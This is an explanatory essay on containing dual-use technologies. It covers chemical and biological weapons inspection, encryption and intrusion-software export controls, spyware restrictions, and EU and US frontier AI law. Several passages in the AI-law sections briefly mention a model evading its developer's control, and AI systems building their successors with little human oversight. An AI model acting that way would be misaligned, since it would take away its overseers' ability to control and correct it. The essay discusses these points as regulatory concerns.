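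A declared stockpile includes only what a government admits to having. Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, that killed more than 1,400 civilians according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the OPCW later established that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Members must declare all their chemical weapons, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule, so Syria should have declared any sarin it kept and any chlorine it meant to use in bombs. But chlorine is easier to hide because nobody has to declare stocks held for waterworks or industry.

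OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but they gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AP, 2026). Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number at more than 70 and said the finds also included ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing chemicals. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which were all empty but counted as chemical weapons under the treaty because of their design. Of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in Syria's declaration, 19 remain open.

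The dispute over tear gas in Ukraine is about purpose alone. The treaty allows police to use tear gas against a riot but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, endorses a Ukrainian report that accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield. A police force can lawfully own thousands of canisters, so counting them would not show whether the treaty was broken. Investigators have to establish who fired them, at whom and where, and Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. Britain also cites unproven allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan.

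The inspectorate is also short of money. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), members had left about 20 million euros unpaid in 2026, roughly a quarter of the OPCW's budget, and its director-general asked all departments to pause operational activities from 1 December.

This record gives some support to the claim that technologies with more uses are harder to contain. Toxic chemicals have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, and several attackers have obtained and used them despite the ban. Still, governments have destroyed whole arsenals without giving up the chemical industry. This is containment of the second degree, and a considerable achievement. It was easier because soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and because governments never relied on gas for their security as they rely on nuclear weapons.

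### The same criterion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a similar criterion. Members may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The treaty has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members exchange annual declarations about their civilian biological work, and *Armes biologiques* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) describes these declarations as voluntary.

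Without inspectors, governments struggle to prove or disprove an accusation. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the treaty through a network of more than 300 laboratories. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he offered no documented evidence. He may well have had none, but no standing inspectorate can visit the laboratories to check. Missing a real violation is more dangerous. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years.

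Biological weapons inspectors would also have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors. Sixty tonnes of thiodiglycol may be more than an ink business needs, but the quantity of bacteria in storage reveals little, because a small sample can grow into a large one within days. The type of organism is more informative, although vaccine makers sometimes need to grow the same pathogens as weapons makers. The range of possible targets adds to the work. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that stronger measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, as well as risks that AI makes possible.

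Ricin and saxitoxin fall under both treaties because they are poisons made by living things. They are listed in Schedule 1, so the OPCW can inspect facilities that make them in declarable amounts. In practice, ricin therefore gets more international scrutiny than a culture of anthrax. Britain is also backing a network of laboratories to analyse such toxins for the OPCW, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

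### What inspectors would have to count in software

A general purpose criterion for software would be easy to write. Any program that can damage a computer or steal its data would count as a weapon, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as a security test that the client has agreed to, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The rule would cover programs nobody has written yet, just as Article II covers new chemicals.

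Quantity would be almost useless as evidence, however, because a security firm with one copy of a break-in tool can make a thousand in a minute, and so can a thief who steals it. Inspectors would have to count something scarcer than copies, which for the largest AI models could be computing power. A data centre, like a chemical plant, has an address and a capacity, and uses a lot of electricity. Its operator could declare how many processors it has, how long customers use them and for what. Such declarations would reveal little about a break-in tool that someone wrote on a laptop.

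Inspectors could also count users. A company that keeps a program on its own servers and sells access can record who uses it and how often, much as a chemical company records its sales. Once the company hands over copies, it can no longer track them, just as the thiodiglycol plant can't track its small customers. But a customer who makes ink with thiodiglycol uses it up, while a customer with a copy of a program can keep using it.

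Testing a program would be like taking samples at the plant. Mustard gas residue is strong evidence because an ink factory has no reason to make mustard gas. A program's ability to break into computers is weaker evidence, since defenders need the same ability to find their own weak points. A clean result would also apply only to the version the inspectors tested, and the owner could change the program the same day.

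The chemical treaty's thresholds would be the hardest part to reproduce. A firm that buys 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol can safely be overlooked, because an army planning to use mustard gas needs many tonnes. One copy of a break-in tool is enough for an attack, so declarations would have to start at one copy.

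## Encryption and hacking tools: export controls on software

Governments can require a licence before anyone sends a program abroad, even though they can't count its copies. The United States did this for decades with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2013 the United States and 40 other countries agreed to similar controls on tools for breaking into computers. In June 2026 the United States applied an export order to two AI models.

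Encryption and hacking tools are equally easy to copy, and both have many legitimate users, but hacking tools have much more offensive potential.

### A munition that shoppers needed

Governments and armies had encryption largely to themselves for most of its history, and American law listed it as a munition. Exporting an encryption program required a licence from the State Department. This requirement was mainly meant to protect the American government's ability to eavesdrop. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes an official who warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications.

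With the internet, ordinary people needed secrecy too. A customer who typed a credit card number into a website in 1995 sent it through a chain of computers belonging to strangers, and a thief at any of them could copy it. Encryption prevented this, but only if both ends of the connection used it, and many customers were abroad. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a strong version to Americans and a much weaker one to everyone else. A shopper in Lyon who ordered from a bookshop in Seattle therefore got the weak protection.

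Encryption software encrypts a shopper's card number the same way it encrypts the date of a cocaine shipment, so no rule about the software could have protected shoppers while exposing smugglers. Officials settled for limiting the encryption's strength. By the early 1990s, they readily approved mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

### How long a 40-bit key lasted

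A key is a string of ones and zeros, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. If the encryption has no other flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one after another.

On 28 January 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. The same day, Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. He had used about 250 idle workstations to test 100 billion keys an hour. Stewart (1997) calculated on a mailing list that Goldberg had tried about 350 billion keys, roughly a third of the total, so he had been a little lucky. But the result was not a fluke, since Clayton records that a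 group organised from Zurich found the key only a few minutes later, with about 1,200 machines.

The longer keys took more computers to find. *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data* (Farber, 1997) relays RSA's announcement that 3,500 computers had found the 48-bit key on 10 February 1997. *Project RC5*, the volunteers' own account, reports that volunteers around the world found the 56-bit key that October and a 64-bit key in 2002.

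| Key length | Possible keys | Time for Goldberg's machines to try them all | Time the contest took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 117 days | 13 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years | 250 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 21,000 years | 1,757 days |

Anyone who built special hardware could find a key much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

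Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 128 barely slows the user's computer, but it makes an attacker's search 2⁸⁸ times as long, or about 300 million billion billion times. The export limit denied foreign customers this protection and left them with encryption that anyone with 250 idle computers could break, not just American agencies.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and users soon copied it abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. Under the export rules of the late 1990s, printed code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did. Anyone abroad could therefore buy such a book and scan the pages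 without having to smuggle the software.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to introduce the Clipper chip, which would give telephone calls strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

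In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine with a code of only 16 bits, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not use the block to decrypt it. The scheme was also voluntary, which was a more basic problem. Criminals could use PGP instead, foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government, and few people bought one.

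The administration tried again at the end of 1996, when it allowed companies to export encryption with longer keys if they gave the police a way to decrypt the data. Most computer companies rejected the condition, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can work backwards from. Many hash functions were freely available. Partly to show that the distinction was absurd, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that used a hash function to encrypt. The source code left out the hash function itself and filled fewer than four printed pages.

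The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the code, the English instructions, or even his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that people read source code as well as run it, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. A case referred to the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The judges concluded that these licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. They kept the ruling narrow, saying that much software is not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer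 runs directly.

The dissenting judge replied that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things, not discuss cryptography. That is surely true of most people, but the majority was right about Bernstein. The same four pages can be both a scientific argument and a component of a machine, so licensing encryption code raises a problem that licensing centrifuges does not.

The ruling never took effect, though many people remember it as the one that freed encryption. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the lower court in 2000 because the government had changed the rules again. Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code, but it did not decide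 whether the export rules were lawful.

The rules had been loosening since 1996, when President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Department of Commerce. In 1998 the government allowed the export of 56-bit products even if they gave police no means of decrypting data. In January 2000 it allowed the export of most products with keys of any length after a review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the authorities. Litigation probably added pressure, and so did American companies, which complained that foreign rivals could sell strong encryption while they could not.

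*Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery 2020) counts encryption among the failed attempts to control a technology with civilian uses. That is fair, but export limits did keep strong encryption out of ordinary products sold abroad for several years. This left shoppers less protected and did little to stop smugglers, who could download PGP. In 2015, after the limits had lost their purpose, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

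### What the police lost

Police and intelligence agencies argue that giving up control of encryption has done significant harm. WhatsApp and similar services now normally use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the companies can't hand over readable messages even under a warrant. Police say that they lose evidence in murder and terrorism cases as a result, and that the encryption hides the exchange of child abuse images. Some of these losses are certainly real, but nobody outside the agencies can measure them properly, because an agency rarely reveals which messages it failed to read.

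Supporters of encryption answer that others can also exploit access built for the police. They gained a strong example in 2024, when American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Police also have other ways to get encrypted messages. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 arrests as a result.

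Officials in the 1990s feared that strong encryption would leave them unable to intercept communications, but the EncroChat arrests suggest that it did not. Encryption has made surveillance more expensive and more selective, since police now often have to break into a particular phone or network instead of tapping a line. Whether this is a loss depends partly on how much one trusts the police with cheap surveillance.

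Governments have since turned from exports to the companies that run encrypted services. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for cloud backups after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access. In August, American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. In the European Union, a 2022 proposal could have forced messaging services to scan for child abuse images, even in encrypted chats. Member governments removed compulsory scanning from their negotiating position in November 2025.

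### What "intrusion software" was meant to catch

The second attempt began during the Arab Spring of 2011, when activists discovered that repressive governments were using Western spyware to read dissidents' email and watch them through their webcams. Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Each member must write the group's control lists into national law before they are binding there. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic to the lists.

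A program counts as intrusion software if it passes two tests. It must have been made or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract data or change how another program normally runs so that the other program carries out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver or operate it, such as the control panel that a police force buys from a spyware company. They did not control the intrusion software itself. If they had, a dissident with an infected phone might have needed a licence to carry the phone across a border.

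Security researchers objected that their own work does the same things. Suppose a program that opens documents sets aside memory for a title of 200 characters but never checks the length. An attacker can make a file with a longer title, so that the extra characters spill into the part of memory that controls what the program does next, and the program then runs the attacker's instructions. To prove that the flaw is dangerous, a researcher who discovers it often has to build the same kind of file, typically one that does something harmless, such as opening the calculator. A thief's version instead runs a program that copies the victim's email. If the file also gets past the computer's protections, both versions meet the definition.

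Ordinary security products can also meet the definition of a controlled hacking tool. Hinck reports that companies including Symantec and FireEye complained that some of their software protects other programs by hooking into them and altering their code. An article in Just Security expressed doubt that any country could write rules that covered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering self-updating programs and information about software flaws.

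### From a worldwide licence to a test of purpose

The American proposal of May 2015 confirmed the researchers' fears. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out a licence requirement for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The requirement would have covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weak points, and unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. Officials would normally have refused a licence for a product that could exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. An American who found a dangerous flaw in a German router might have had to apply for a licence before explaining it fully to the manufacturer.

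The Department of Commerce received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to change the international text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new text narrowed the control from software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to software for its "command and control". It also exempted programs that only carry out authorised updates, and technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

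The United States adopted this version in its own rules in October 2021, effective March 2022. Exporters may send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence (Federal Register, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). They generally need one for government customers in a long list of countries, and for most private customers in a shorter list of countries of particular concern. They also need one for any customer, in any country, if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

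This last condition depends on purpose, like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nobody inspects the customer after the sale. A bank that buys a penetration-testing tool for its own network can later use it against a competitor's, and the exporter has broken no rule unless it had reason to expect the misuse.

Officials expected the burden to be small. Federal Register (2022) counts 980 shipments in the existing product categories in 2020, worth $39 million, of which 120 would have needed a licence. Researchers were more concerned, because they would sometimes have to find out whether a foreign colleague worked for a government before sharing their work. The department acknowledged this difficulty but kept the requirement because spies could otherwise pose as researchers. The rules are also hard to follow. The department's guidance (Bureau of Industry and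 Security, 2022) contains at least 30 questions, including whether a penetration-testing tool that contains encryption counts as an encryption product or a hacking tool.

Encryption had become easier to export than hacking tools, so a seller could have added encryption to a hacking tool and shipped it under the looser encryption rules, avoiding the condition about unauthorised use. The US Commerce Department closed this gap in May 2022. The rules still deliberately exclude software that anyone can download freely, including several well-known attack toolkits.

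### Controlling the spyware companies

Governments have had more success restricting the companies that sell spyware than restricting the code. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, on a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can supply to it. An executive order in March 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. Since 2021 European Union law has let governments require an export licence for surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list, if the exporter knows the buyer may use them for repression. Britain and France started a separate international effort in 2024, which produced a voluntary code of practice for governments the following year.

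Private lawsuits have added to the pressure. WhatsApp sued NSO for attacking its users, and in 2025 a jury awarded it about $168 million. The judge later cut the damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. American policy was softening by then. The immigration authorities revived a contract with another spyware maker, Paragon, in 2025, and that December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the spyware group Intellexa. Governments find these controls awkward because many of them buy spyware themselves. The spread of encryption has given them more reason to buy it, because spyware on a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them.

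Harris argues in *Concluding Observations* that the absence of choke points makes it nearly impossible to control the development of cyber weapons. This is true of an amateur with a laptop, but less true of a company like NSO, which has an address, employees and a bank account. NSO must also keep finding new flaws because Apple and Google keep repairing the old ones. A stolen copy of its product may therefore become useless within months, unlike a stolen copy of PGP, which would have worked for years.

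A delay of a few months can still give defenders time to repair a flaw. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool, reportedly built by America's National Security Agency, that exploited a single flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. A month later an attacker built it into WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, locking files and demanding a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The stolen tool was very narrow and had belonged to one of the most secretive organisations in the world, so the leak had little to do with generality. Microsoft had released a repair in March, and computers that had installed it were safe from the tool.

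## The EU AI Act and American frontier laws: regulating uses, models or developers

Export officials could at least describe a hacking tool by its purpose, which is to get into other people's computers. Lawmakers writing an AI law have to choose whether to cover what people do with the software (use-based regulation), the model inside it (model-based regulation) or the company that develops the model (entity-based regulation). The European Union started with uses and later added models. American states have mostly combined model-based and entity-based regulation.

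### A model with no intended purpose

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. The proposal banned a few purposes, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour. It classed others as high-risk, including sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs and let a person oversee the system, while one selling a spam filter would have almost no duties.

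The Commission's scheme relied on AI systems having an intended purpose, which suited most AI products of the time. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications knows who will buy it, what data it will process and roughly what could go wrong. But OpenAI had been offering access to its language model GPT-3 since 2020, and customers could use it to write recipes or rank job applicants. It didn't fit the scheme because it had no single intended purpose.

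A draft of the EU AI Act that circulated among member governments in November 2021 would have regulated general-purpose AI systems only once someone gave them a high-risk purpose. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect their own young AI companies. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

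The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The definition also mentions self-supervision, a training method in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data, such as the next word in a sentence. Because "significant" has no obvious boundary, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

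Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

These rules work alongside the rules on uses. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model needs the model's documentation to meet the company's own duties. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can count in law as the provider of a high-risk system.

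The Act adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, which means risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can try to show that the model is less capable than the amount of training suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users.

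The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

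Using these powers may be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered after repeated delays and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile. One of those delays moved the main duties for high-risk uses, which the Commission designed first, to December 2027 and August 2028, so they will be the last part of the law to take effect.

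Researchers also disagree about whether the Act will protect anyone outside Europe. The same trained model can serve every market, so a company might write fuller documentation for European customers and change nothing else. But the EU's code of practice for these models calls for safety measures in the model itself, and maintaining a less safe version for other countries would cost extra. Schwab and colleagues cite both arguments. Documentation rules seem likely to benefit only European customers, while any duty that forces a developer to retrain the model seems likely to benefit people elsewhere too.

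### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the computing used in training, or *training compute*, with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

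Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the European threshold but well under half of 10²⁶, the usual American threshold. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

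Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also depends on costly chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, and this made it a choke point somewhat like enriched uranium. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that, as long as larger training runs were the main source of progress, regulators could follow the leading companies by tracking their scarce resources and could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the size of the run.

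The resemblance weakens with time because AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, while a bomb maker still needs kilograms of plutonium. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Based on those 37 billion parameters, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, yet V3 did better than the Llama model on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests.

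Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a model writes 50,000 words of reasoning about a problem instead of 500, it does roughly a hundred times as much computing, but its training compute stays the same.

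Even the total computing used to train a model is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training text, or used in a run that failed and had to restart. A harder case is a model that discovers a more efficient design for its successor, because the successor may then fall below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game the count if regulators let them leave out repeated work and abandoned branches. These questions can be answered, but each state could answer them differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state and not in another.

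Compute thresholds also become too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more companies can afford to cross them with models that are no longer exceptional. Raising a threshold solves that problem but exempts more small, efficient models. Compute may still be the best single number available to a regulator before a model exists, but regulators should also consider test results afterwards. The European power to add models below the threshold is valuable because it lets regulators act on those results.

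### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments often regulate at the wrong time. While a technology is new, they could change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with motor cars.

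The European Commission was in a similar position in 2021. It foresaw the real problem of biased recruitment software but made no provision for ChatGPT. Two years later the Parliament knew much more about general models, but by then millions of people were using them and three of the largest member governments were resisting binding rules.

Generality makes both sides of the dilemma worse. A regulator can foresee fewer of a general technology's effects at the start, and more kinds of business depend on it later. A rule that forces a change in a recruitment program inconveniences recruiters, but one that changes a widely used language model may affect hospitals, law firms and schools on the same day.

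The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) explains that acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier recommends setting triggers in advance, so that stricter controls begin automatically if a dangerous capability or a pattern of incidents appears.

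Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The AI Act partly follows this advice, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. But corrections also need to be quick. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and in that time the leading developers went from GPT-3 to models that could pass a bar exam.

### California, New York and Illinois

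The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so states have acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), informed a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

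SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the definition reproduced by CounselStack, the total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

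The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

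The revenue trigger spares small companies and universities, but a developer's revenue does not measure how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing avoids the heaviest duties, however capable its model is.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses the same compute and revenue triggers as California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. Illinois has since adopted SB 315. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, classes it with the California and New York laws as a statute on frontier safety frameworks.

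ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. This is a fair criticism of SB 53, which lets a company publish an undemanding framework and then comply with it. The EU Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, but it leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code.

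### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a federal law should preempt, or replace, the state ones. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Much of the draft concerns other matters, including children's online safety, unauthorised copies of people's voices and faces, and audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias.

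In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft bill also uses 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI and Google have published proposals too, but none of these drafts and proposals has force unless Congress adopts it.

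The House draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, while letting them regulate how people use them. Both the ban on state rules and the new federal audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Collingridge would probably have approved of the expiry date, because he argued that decisions about technology should be easy to reverse. The ban on state rules drew many critics, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two software industry associations supported the draft.

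The sponsors then split up the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act would change which companies are covered. According to PolicyRisk, it defines a large frontier developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to publish a framework and be audited annually. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that the very largest would need licensed outside organisations to assess their safety work continuously.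 The revenue threshold is a tenth of California's, so the bill could cover some smaller companies if they also spend enough. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from these duties.

The bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), mentions no power to lower them. The official could exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but apparently could not extend the law to an efficient model such as DeepSeek's V3.

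None of these proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than itself. It would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

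| Law or proposal | Model trigger | Company trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Significant generality | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
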